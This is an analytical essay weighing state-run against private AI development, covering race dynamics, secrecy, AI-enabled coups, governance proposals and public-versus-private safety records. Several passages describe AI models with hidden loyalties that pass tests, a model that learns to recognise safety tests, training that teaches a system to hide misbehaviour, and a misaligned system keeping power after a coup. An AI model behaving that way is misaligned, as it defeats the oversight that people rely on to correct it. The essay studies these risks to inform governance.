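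Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument his premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. An American project would then threaten the survival of China and Russia, which might steal the technology or attack the data centres before the work was finished. The Americans would lose their lead if the spying worked, and their rivals would have more reason to attack if it didn't.

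China might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would have to be close. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a country in a close race can't slow down to work on safety without losing its lead. The same premises also make loss of control more likely. One system could overpower every army only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and its developers would then have very little time to learn how to control it.

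Katzke and Futerman use an example to explain why a government that knows all this might race anyway. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and end humanity. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as being as disastrous as human extinction. That government would go ahead, but it would hold back if an agreement with inspections cut the 20% to 5%.

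They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. For example, in a trust dilemma both sides might get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back always the best choice, so there would be no dilemma.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will, so inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

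However, this result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a state expects 9 instead, because it is confident it can control the system and avoid a war, it needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will keep to the treaty. If it expects more than 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma and the treaty fails. A government that sees little danger is therefore much harder to hold to an agreement.

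Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but that is doubtful when companies build huge data centres to train and sell commercial products. Katzke and Futerman accept that training spread over many sites would make control harder.

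Their argument is also more against racing than against state ownership, since a private company on the verge of superintelligence would alarm Beijing too. A state project would make the military purpose harder to deny. But a government can sign a treaty about its own project and order the work to stop, while it would need new laws or powers to bind private companies.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

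An open project could hardly protect its weights from foreign spies. But governments that classify a programme also tend to classify the test results, accidents and internal arguments that outsiders would need in order to notice a mistake.

Outside critics matter because they are unlikely to share all of the developers' blind spots. If a competent reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a hidden flaw in a model, five independent reviewers have an 83% chance of finding it between them. A secret project can also hire five reviewers, but they are less independent if they all work for the same organisation and see only what it shows them. Forethought expects a single project to leave fewer people with both the technical skill and the motive to expose malpractice, since many of these people now work at rival companies.

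Secrecy can also divide knowledge within a project. To limit what any one spy could steal, security officers tell each team only what it needs for its own task. One team might know that a model saw many examples of safety tests during training, while another finds that it passes those tests unusually well. Together they might realise that the model has learned to recognise a test, but if the rules keep them apart, each may see nothing wrong.

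Bad news may also fail to reach the top. If four layers of management lie between an engineer and the minister in charge, and each passes on a warning 80% of the time, the minister hears it only 41% of the time. In an open project, a journalist or an outside researcher could tell the minister directly. Secrecy also weakens political supervision. Even Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, because Congress knew so little about the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman add that a government in a race would design its most powerful technology without any public say in it.

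Companies keep secrets as well. They hide unreleased models from competitors, and employees who hold shares have a financial reason to stay quiet. But an employee who leaks a company's secrets usually risks a lawsuit, while one who leaks classified information risks prison. Customers can also test the products a company sells, whereas a military project may have no customers.

In principle, a state could lock up the weights and still let independent experts see the safety results. The main obstacle is that an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping its promises may also reveal military secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman found this problem in their research on arms control, and Katzke and Futerman discuss it. Safety results have the same problem, since a report on what a model might do if it escaped also shows what it can do as a weapon. A government could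 show such results to cleared experts outside the project, but it is much less likely to publish them.

### Would officials see the danger?

The racing models assume that everyone knows how dangerous the technology is. One argument against a state project is that officials would understand the danger less well than the people who build AI today.

A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much underestimating the risk could matter. If teams perceive only a share k of the true risk and nobody knows anyone's capability, equilibrium safety becomes 1 − 1/k + μ/(ne), kept between 0 and 1. For the two hostile states, with μ = 1 and e = 1, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if they perceive 80% of the risk, and to 0 if they perceive only two-thirds of it. Lower enmity can make up for this. With an enmity of 0.5, states that perceive 80% of the risk choose a safety level of 0.75,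 which is higher than that of five companies that perceive all of the risk but have an enmity of 0.4.

The companies have most of the relevant expertise because they train the frontier models and see how those models misbehave before release. A government can hire some of their staff or order the companies to report what they find. Aschenbrenner expected the government to go further and move the core research team, a few hundred people, to a secure site. Such a state project would start with much of the companies' technical knowledge.

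A state project would not necessarily get the companies' safety staff. Some researchers would fail a security check or refuse to work on a weapon, and Katzke and Futerman think that intense surveillance could put off the most talented. Those who did join would lose some of their influence, because they could not publicly explain a resignation as safety researchers at a company can. Whether the project kept its safety experts would depend on the terms it offered, which neither Aschenbrenner nor his critics have worked out.

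Expertise also has to reach the people who make the decisions. The head of an AI company deals with AI all day, while a president has many other concerns and may hear about a technical problem in a two-page summary. Aschenbrenner himself describes how slowly American officials grasped that an atomic bomb was possible. After Einstein's letter of 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and in 1941 a government committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Officials may be no quicker to recognize a danger from AI than they were to recognize that opportunity.

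A company that sees the danger may still carry on. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A government that understood the risk as well as they do could impose a pause on every company in its territory. So in the domestic race, a moderately well-informed state might do better than very well-informed companies, if it were willing to use that power.

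There has been little systematic research on how officials would cope with transformative AI. An early attempt is *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2013. The researcher Jonah Sinick looked for past events that resembled the arrival of AGI. The ideal case would be a global threat, with little precedent and uncertain timing, that endangered the policy-makers themselves and called for long preparation and international cooperation.

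Most of the cases were a poor fit. Climate change harms poor countries most, so the officials in charge have less personal reason to act. Smallpox had existed for millennia before the campaign to eradicate it. The highest estimate of losses from solar storms is about $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

That crisis was the most useful comparison. It hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it. Senior officials dismissed a regulator's warnings about excessive borrowing, and nobody took charge of some risks because they fell outside every agency's remit. Sinick called this a "small but significant" challenge to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI risk successfully. He also thought that leaders had made many poor decisions before and during the Cuban missile crisis, when their own lives were at stake,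 although he had studied it only briefly. The international response to ozone-damaging chemicals may have been surprisingly quick, but he had not studied that closely either.

MIRI drew no confident conclusions, and the study is too limited to support any. Its account of the financial crisis relies on a single book. That account reflects at least as badly on private firms as on officials, since the causes it lists include reckless mortgage lending, poor work by the rating agencies and pay schemes that rewarded bankers for taking huge risks. The officials were also regulating an industry rather than running their own project.

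## Arguments about tyranny: state power and company power

Officials who understood AI perfectly could still cause a disaster by using it to seize or keep power. So could the head of a company. The case for fearing this more from a state project than from a private developer rests on four premises:

1. A state already commands soldiers, police and prisons, while a company does not.
2. Rulers have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse.
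3. AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials, and its owner could train it never to refuse.
4. A single national project would have no domestic rivals with the skill and the motive to expose an abuse.

Together, these arguments imply that a state project would give perfectly obedient AI to the people who already have the most force. A chief executive with the same AI would still have to acquire that force.

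History only partly supports the premise about refusal. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his men against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed. Even so, a ruler who depends on people has to consider what they will accept, and he could stop doing so if machines replaced them.

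### How AI could replace the people who refuse

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

The most direct way to seize power is to replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to the leader. Human followers differ from one another, so a plotter can't count on all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 officers hear of an illegal order and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. A thousand copies of one AI model would probably all behave alike, so if the model has a 1% chance of leaking the order, the chance that no copy leaks it is about 99%. A great deal therefore depends on who controls the model's training. If the developer trained it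 to refuse illegal orders, every copy would refuse, and the same uniformity could protect the public.

A plotter could also give AI systems hidden loyalties. These systems would pass ordinary tests and serve their users well, but act for the plotter when it mattered. If they helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. An army might install thousands of them without knowing they were loyal to the plotter.

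A few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a campaign, sway public opinion or attack computer networks. Opponents with weaker systems might not understand what was happening in time to stop it.

Heads of state and heads of companies could try any of these methods, but some would be easier for one than the other. A president can openly order the army to buy obedient machines, while a chief executive has no army. Hidden loyalties would suit the executive better, because they could give him control of the state's weapons. A company that supplies AI to the armed forces may therefore be as dangerous as a state project, even though it owns no weapons.

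A coup of this kind could also lead to loss of control over the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to take power for them, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself.

### What a single project would change

In their analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose a single Western AI project, mainly because they expect a merger to concentrate power in several ways.

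The project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced. Hidden loyalties would also be easier to install, because fewer outside experts could find them.

People outside the project would probably have worse AI. A company that keeps its best system to itself loses customers to a rival selling one nearly as good, but a monopoly has no such reason to sell. The gap between the project and everyone else could therefore grow, which would give insiders the exclusive access they would need for a coup.

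The project would also be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. Hadshar and Davidson consider this dangerous because the project gains the state's other resources, and project and government become less able to restrain each other.

A careful design could reduce these effects. The government could limit the project to safety testing and "pre-training", the first and most expensive stage of training. It could also require the project to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access, and forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold, because a government can reverse its own policy, while competing companies have to keep selling to survive. They had seen no plan that would stop a central project from ignoring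 its checks once it was powerful enough.

Their argument is weaker if power would become concentrated anyway, for example if one company pulled so far ahead that its rivals could no longer restrain it. In that case, they suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Without some such rule, the presence of several companies today does not guarantee that power will stay divided.

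### Whether a tyranny could last

Abuse of AI by rulers would be much worse if nobody could ever remove them. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) studied what might make a totalitarian government permanent. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thought that they needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and that the main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

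He saw succession as their weak point. The leaders who succeeded Stalin and Mao cared less about remaking society and loosened the system. Richer and freer countries abroad also made it harder to keep believing in the cause. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, similarly lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the usual ways these states ended.

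AI could weaken the limits on tyranny. A system that kept enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death would solve the problem of succession. Constant surveillance could catch resistance early. If one project came to dominate the world, no foreign army could defeat it, and no free country would be left for people to compare it with.

In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

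These estimates are guesses, and Caplan's predate modern AI. But he thought lasting tyranny was 250 times as likely under a single world government as in a world that kept all its countries. That is a reason to fear any project that could let its owner rule the world, whether the owner is a state or a company.

### The case against a company

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favours a government-led project. It starts from a scenario in which developers can make AGI do what they intend, and AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. The first project to reach superintelligence might then automate nearly the whole economy, build its own army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. Whoever governed that project would in effect govern the world, and would decide whether to give any of that power back.

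A company would be badly suited to this role. Its AI might answer to the chief executive, who would probably become an autocrat. If it answered to the board, the chief executive could outwit the directors, collude with them and the largest shareholders, or stop obeying the board after gaining AGI. Even if the company's rules held, its largest shareholders, a small part of society, would rule. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. Democracy is the best method yet tried, and governments have a better claim to rule than companies do.

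Forethought adds that a government would probably step in before a private project became so powerful. The result would still be a state project, but one set up in a hurry and without allies.

The state's power over companies also favors private development. A private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own state starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. No one within the country has comparable power over a state project. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but doing so is dangerous. A state project is therefore more likely to gain this kind of power, though a company would be more likely to abuse it if it did gain it.

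The risk of tyranny depends on both a developer's chance of gaining world power and its chance of abusing that power. To use invented numbers, if a company has a 5% chance of gaining world power and an 80% chance of abusing it, the risk is 4%. If a state project has a 15% chance of gaining it and a 30% chance of abusing it, the risk is 4.5%. If the state's chance of abusing it were 20% instead, its risk would fall to 3%, making it the safer choice. Nobody has good estimates of any of these probabilities.

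Forethought argues only that the prospect of a de facto world government makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be, and leaves open whether such a project would be best overall. If rivals soon catch up, or if AI takes many years to transform the economy, the first developer will not gain that kind of power. A company would then remain subject to the law, and the older worry about what a state might do with obedient soldiers would matter more.

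### Democracies and dictatorships

How well the four premises hold depends on the kind of government that would run the project.

| Premise | Stable democracy | Weakening democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state already holds the force | True, but courts, elections and a legislature limit its use | True, and those limits are failing | True, with few limits |
| Soldiers and officials can refuse | Seldom necessary, because voters can remove a leader | Often the main restraint left | Very dangerous for them, though rulers still fear it |
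| AI could replace them | The legislature can refuse to pay for it | The leader can present it as a way to save money | The ruler can simply order it |
| One project removes rivals who could expose abuse | A real loss, but the press and the opposition remain | A severe loss | A small loss, because companies already have to obey |

The premises are least worrying in a stable democracy, but a state project could outlast the conditions that made it safe. A careful government might set it up, and ten years later a leader who wanted to stay in office for life might inherit it, along with its staff, its computing power and any legal powers it had. A fair assessment has to cover future governments as well as the one that starts the project.

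The argument is strongest in a weakening democracy. Officials who stall, judges who insist on warrants and soldiers who take their oath seriously may be all that prevents a dictatorship, and AI could replace many of them at once. Private ownership gives some protection, since a leader would have to subdue several companies. A company can refuse the government's demands, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, whereas a leader can usually dismiss an agency head who refuses. But a government can also threaten a company's contracts and licences. And the state might not try to restrain a friendly chief executive who offered to share his AI with the leader, in which case the check that *AGI and World Government* relies on would fail.

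Under a dictatorship, it makes little difference whether an AI laboratory is private or state-owned, because a private one can't refuse the ruler for long. AI would mainly change the ruler's relations with his own followers. He could depend less on generals who might overthrow him, but he would have to worry about whoever trained the AI. A cautious dictator might therefore prefer several competing projects to a single one.

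### Which organisations have done more harm?

The historical record seems to count heavily against states. The debate about that record began with a different question, whether the usual argument for AI risk is sound. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* that the record of corporations gives reason to doubt it, because corporations can do far more than any individual, yet they have neither destroyed humanity nor gradually taken control of its future.

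One reply was that she had chosen the wrong organisations, because the American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any corporation. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times, and some have gained enormous power and brought disaster on their people. If powerful organisations are a guide to powerful AI, the most powerful ones should count the most.

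But the reply also allowed that corporations might have behaved the same way if they had been the strongest organisations. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and some companies might keep them if they could. The English East India Company, for example, had its own army and ruled much of India. It governed Bengal when a famine killed millions of people around 1770, and the British government did not end its rule until 1858. The company's conduct gives little reason to think private owners would use political power more gently than governments.

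The 100 million deaths cited in *The totalitarian threat* are poor evidence about a project in a working democracy, because they happened under unaccountable governments. They do show how much more harm a state can do once it has escaped control. Companies have rarely had the chance to do harm on that scale, but a company with superintelligence would.

### Spreading ownership

Bostrom proposes "open global investment" as an alternative to a national project. One or more companies would build AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate them. The companies would have unusually strong protection against seizure. He calls the result a kind of dual veto, because a company could resist improper demands from the state, and the state could stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous system.

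He also argues that this would be fairer, because a US national project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He puts the project's Gini coefficient, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality, at 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal say. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures are close to 1, and they measure how widely people share the stakes rather than how easily they could stop an autocrat.

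The risk of tyranny depends more on who holds the votes than on who receives the profits. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry 1 vote each, while a special class that might go to the founders carries 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all in the special class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A company could therefore sell shares to half the world and still be controlled by one person. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely.

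He suggests placing some data centres abroad to deter the host government from seizing the company. Others could shut down unless enough countries kept sending them a coded message. These measures would make it much harder for a president to take over the AI, but they would also make it harder for an honest government to take over a company whose chief executive was planning a coup. The state could still pass laws and order the company to stop, but if the chief executive ignored the order, the same measures would help him. The proposal reduces the danger from the state partly by weakening the main check on the company.

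Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, and the government suppressed its competitors, the lack of rivals would again be a problem. And even a large number of shareholders would be unlikely to discover a hidden loyalty in a model.

### A coalition of democracies

Giving several governments a share in an AGI project would address the danger that one leader captures it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire companies to do the work, and its members would ban any other frontier AI training on their territory.

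The United States would have 52% of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and it would take two-thirds of the founders to unlock the model. Each would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

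An American president who wanted to make the AI loyal to himself would therefore need five of the other eight founders to agree. If each independently had a 10% chance of agreeing, again an invented figure, his chance of success would be about 1 in 2,300. But their decisions would not really be independent, since the president could threaten or bribe all of them. He might also try to seize the American data centres, which would hold half the project's computing power, while the unlocked model was running. Stopping him would then depend on whether the switches worked and whether an ally dared to use them.

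Forethought gives two reasons to expect a coalition to resist dictatorship. Its members would insist on safeguards because each would fear the others. The typical member would also object to dictatorship, because few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. Forethought does not want a global democracy to run the project. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

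The coalition would be more dangerous in one respect, because outsiders could hardly restrain it if its own checks failed. It would have more force than any single member and would control most of the chip supply. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* goes further and proposes a single facility for advanced AI, with a ban on such work everywhere else. That would end races between developers but also remove every independent rival that could expose an abuse.

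The founders would renegotiate the arrangement within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. This avoids deciding too early how the future will be governed. But by then, the members who controlled the AI might have little reason to give up their advantage, and the others might be unable to make them.

Forethought tentatively considers a coalition the best feasible option, though it worries that a coalition could be bureaucratic and could concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. A coalition is clearly better than a project that one president controls. Whether it is better than several companies depends on how likely the world is to end up with a single dominant project anyway.

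### Safeguards inside a national project

If a government insists on its own project, it can still divide authority within it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a civilian board of technical experts with legal power from Congress. The team building a model would have to convince the board of the model's safety before training began, after the first stage of training, before staff used it internally and before it gained access to new systems or data. Approval would require more than a simple majority.

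The report, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, suggests choosing the board's members much like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints the nuclear board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The AGI board would have more power than the nuclear board, whose recommendations the Energy Department must respond to but can reject.

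Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any technician could halt a training run by calling a designated colleague, though longer pauses would need more senior approval. An employee could raise a safety concern anonymously, through a representative, with a panel outside the employee's chain of command. A special inspector general could audit the project, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe before each new stage. Hastings-Woodhouse would also widen whistleblower law, because a worker may have good reason to fear a disaster without being able to prove a "substantial and specific danger".

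These measures mainly guard against loss of control. They would give people who noticed a dangerous system the means to stop it, and make it harder for a leader in a hurry to overrule them. They could also expose a system's hidden loyalty, if the auditors knew how to look for one and could examine how the system was trained.

These safeguards would do much less against a president who wanted to abuse an AI that worked perfectly. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it away from decisions about strategic use as far as possible. This stops a few experts from gaining too much power, but the board could approve a reliable model and have no say over its use against the opposition. The board's independence would depend on the Senate, which might support the president. He could also try to dismiss the auditors, just as inspectors general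 were dismissed during the DOGE cost-cutting drive.

Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves the concentration of power out of her study, although she wants the project's own Geopolitics Division to prepare a plan for responding to an internal power grab. The plan would be of little use if that division answered to the people attempting the power grab. Courts, Congress and the armed forces would need enough information to recognize the attempt and enough independent power to stop it, including AI systems that the plotters did not control.

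## Accident and violation rates at public and private plants

American towns and companies both run power stations, hospitals and waterworks, and the same environmental laws apply to both kinds of owner. Inspectors' records therefore give some idea of how often each kind breaks the rules and how often the regulator acts on the violations.

### When the offender is another government

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Its clean-air sample covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. Its drinking-water sample covers 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, and governments owned 89% of them.

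They chose these industries because public and private hospitals do much the same work, whereas a town incinerator has little in common with a company's aluminium smelter. Their regressions control for size, past violations, state and year, and for poverty, unemployment and ethnic make-up in the surrounding county.

| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Significant at the 5% level? |
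|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations of drinking-water law | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations of drinking-water law | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

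The gaps are small in absolute terms. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to violate clean-air law in a given year. A public water utility would commit one extra health violation roughly every fifty years, and one extra monitoring violation, such as a missed sample or a late report, every five or six years. Other features of a plant mattered far more than who owned it. Public ownership raised the odds of a clean-air violation by about 15%, while being a major source of pollution nearly tripled them.

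Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by arguing that governments find it harder than companies to comply with the law, risk less by breaking it and are harder to punish. A company that needs a new filter can usually recover the money through its prices, while a town manager has to persuade reluctant politicians to approve higher charges. The manager also risks less by breaking the law, because he has no shareholders to lose and may have friends in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings and court cases when environmental law stood in the way of its Tellico Dam, and then got an exemption from Congress.

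Regulators have their own reasons to go easy on public bodies. A fine on a town falls on the people they are supposed to protect. Regulators can threaten to close a company and expect another to take its place, but as Konisky and Teodoro point out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not realistically put the US Navy out of business. Regulators may also rely on a public body's services, or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants. If managers expect this leniency, they have even less reason to comply.

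The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on violations. Only one of the three results on penalties is statistically significant, and Konisky and Teodoro inferred regulators' motives from earlier research, much of it case studies of federal agencies, rather than observing them. Public facilities may also have harder jobs, since they often serve places and patients that no company wants, and county statistics would only partly reflect that. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air sample to all the larger polluters, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer significant. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

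### Disagreement about drinking water

Wallsten and Kosec (2008) used the same federal drinking water records but reached a different conclusion in *The Effects of Ownership and Benchmark Competition*. They studied every community water system in the country from 1997 to 2003 and found that ownership generally made no difference to compliance. They also found that systems broke the law less often where customers or regulators could compare them with others. Konisky and Teodoro dispute the conclusion about ownership and say that the study's own results contain several differences between public and private systems.

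Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, used more than two million violation records. They found that public water systems more often exceeded the limits on contaminants or failed to treat water properly, but that private systems more often failed to test and report. Konisky and Teodoro found the opposite on testing, perhaps partly because their earlier study left out small systems.

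Fu and colleagues suggest that some private companies may have better contamination records partly because they skip tests when they expect bad results. States issued formal orders for about 9% of contamination violations but only 4% of testing violations, and many private systems that missed a sample never submitted it later. Crandall (2018), in *Is your facility's drinking water safe?*, relayed a study of 17,900 systems from the private water industry's association that also linked private ownership to better compliance. Skipped tests may have hidden contamination in that study too.

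The records are unreliable about which water systems are public and which are private. *Private Water Utilities*, a report from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that the EPA does not define the ownership types for the states that submit the data or correct the states' mistakes. Random errors in recorded ownership would make public and private systems look more alike than they are.

Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, avoided several of these problems by studying water systems that changed owner. Using records from four states, she compared how water quality changed after towns sold their systems to companies with how it changed at similar systems that stayed public. Violations fell by about 1.4 per system. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20%, and an index of those that pose an immediate threat to health fell by 30%. The contaminant results matter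 most because a company cannot improve them just by choosing which rule to break.

This is the best evidence in the group that private owners can run a dangerous service more safely, though it is a working paper. The fall of 1.4 violations is larger than the sample average of 1.17, so the towns that sold must have been doing worse than average. A well-run public system might gain nothing from a sale. Private systems in her data also charged more, and the extra money may explain some of the improvement. The studies she cites on how contracting out public health care affects patient deaths have mixed results.

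### Nuclear reactors after deregulation

Critics of private AI development worry that companies will cut corners on the safety of a technology that could kill thousands. American nuclear power offers a test of that fear. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned the reactors, and state commissions set prices that covered their costs plus a fair return. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and over the following years utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety.

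Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved instead. The details here come from the version in her dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013). She followed 103 reactors and compared the change in safety at those that moved to the new owners with the change at the rest. This comparison removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any trend they share. The two groups had similar safety records before the transfers began.

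| Measure | Total change after transfer | Change for a given amount of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |

None of the totals is significant at the 5% level, so the only firm conclusion from them is that safety did not get much worse. The data rule out a rise of more than about 6% in shutdowns, but not a rise of 25% in fires, which are rare. The second column adjusts for the new owners running their reactors for more of the year, which gave accidents more chances to happen. With that adjustment, the falls in shutdowns and enforcement actions are significant. Workers' radiation exposure also seems to have fallen, but the estimates are imprecise.

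Nearly all the owners in this comparison were private companies before and after the transfers, and the same federal regulator inspected every reactor. Hausman's study therefore tests the effect of the profit motive and gives no direct evidence about how a state would run a reactor.

A stronger profit motive probably helped because a reactor, once built, is cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money every day it is shut down. A price-regulated utility could buy power elsewhere and pass much of the cost on to its customers, but the new owners had to bear the loss themselves. That gave them more reason to prevent breakdowns, and many of the repairs that prevent a breakdown also prevent an accident. Entergy, one of the new owners, flew a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another on the company jet to fix a generator.

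Companies with more to lose from a shutdown also have more reason to hide a problem. Hausman chose measures that are hard to falsify, such as sudden drops in power, which the electricity grid's meters record. She also found fewer violations for withholding information or for punishing workers who raised safety concerns, though such cases are too rare to be strong evidence.

The result may not hold where poor safety doesn't reduce output. A reactor with careless guards or badly stored spent fuel can keep producing electricity for sale, so only the regulator's power to close it gives the owner a financial reason to fix these problems. An owner about to shut a reactor permanently also has little reason to spend money on it. Private operators had also set up their own inspectorate after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because they realised that one more accident anywhere might close all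 their plants.

### Chinese coal mines

During China's coal boom of the early 2000s, official figures showed far fewer deaths per tonne at large state mines than at small township and village mines, which local communities often owned on paper while private contractors ran them. An official quoted by International Coal News blamed small mines for more than 70% of the year's accidents and deaths. If they dug a third of the coal, their death rate per tonne would be more than four and a half times that of the other mines. The real gap may have been wider, since owners routinely falsified death counts, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*.

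Much of this gap comes from differences in machinery. World Coal's *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low* quotes the head of China's work-safety agency as saying that by 2015 about 95% of the largest mines used robotic equipment, while small and medium ones still relied on manual labour. A mine that needs ten times as many people to dig a tonne of coal will have ten times as many deaths per tonne, even if each miner faces the same danger.

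A comparison with the United States suggests how large this effect can be. China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights group, cited figures from the official news agency that put China's death rate per tonne at 100 times the American rate, and a Chinese miner's output at 2.2% of an American miner's. The Chinese death rate per miner was therefore about 2.2 times the American rate. No comparable figures separate the effects of machinery and ownership within China, but deaths per tonne must exaggerate how much more careful the state mines were.

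The state still deserves some of the credit because it paid for the machines, while small operators often lacked even the equipment to extract explosive gas. But private ownership does not by itself make mines deadly. American coal companies are almost all private, and in 2005 their mines had 0.04 deaths per million tonnes, compared with 2.73 in China as a whole.

China's small mines were also largely uninspected. A speaker at a 2004 U.S. congressional hearing said that Beijing had some control over safety in the large state mines and virtually none over the small private ones. China Labour Bulletin's *Bone and Blood* blames collusion between mine owners and the local officials who were supposed to enforce the rules. This is the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro found, because here the regulator was softer on private operators, who could share their profits with local officials.

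Beijing later tightened the rules and closed thousands of small mines. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) considers it almost certain that the official figures reflect some real progress since 2003, though he attributes it partly to economic growth and a changing labour market. If the closures helped, the state saved lives by controlling who could mine, which didn't require it to own every mine.

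### What carries over to AI

These studies can compare owners because small failures are common. The average American reactor had nearly one unplanned shutdown or power change a year. Meltdowns are too rare for this kind of comparison. From 1996 to 2009, the reactors in Hausman's study ran for about 1,440 reactor-years without one. When an event hasn't happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its chance per trial is about 3/n, which here is one in 480 per reactor-year. If the true chance were one in 10,000, the expected number of meltdowns would be 0.14. The new owners could have doubled or halved the risk, and the record would probably look the same. Worldwide, meltdowns such as Chernobyl, under a state operator, and Fukushima, under a private one, are still too few and too different to support a comparison.

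Small failures are useful evidence about reactors because engineers know much about which ones lead to larger accidents. Nobody has comparable knowledge about transformative AI, so it is unclear whether a company whose current models seldom misbehave is less likely to lose control of a much more capable one. Training away the misbehaviour that testers can see might even teach a system to hide the rest.

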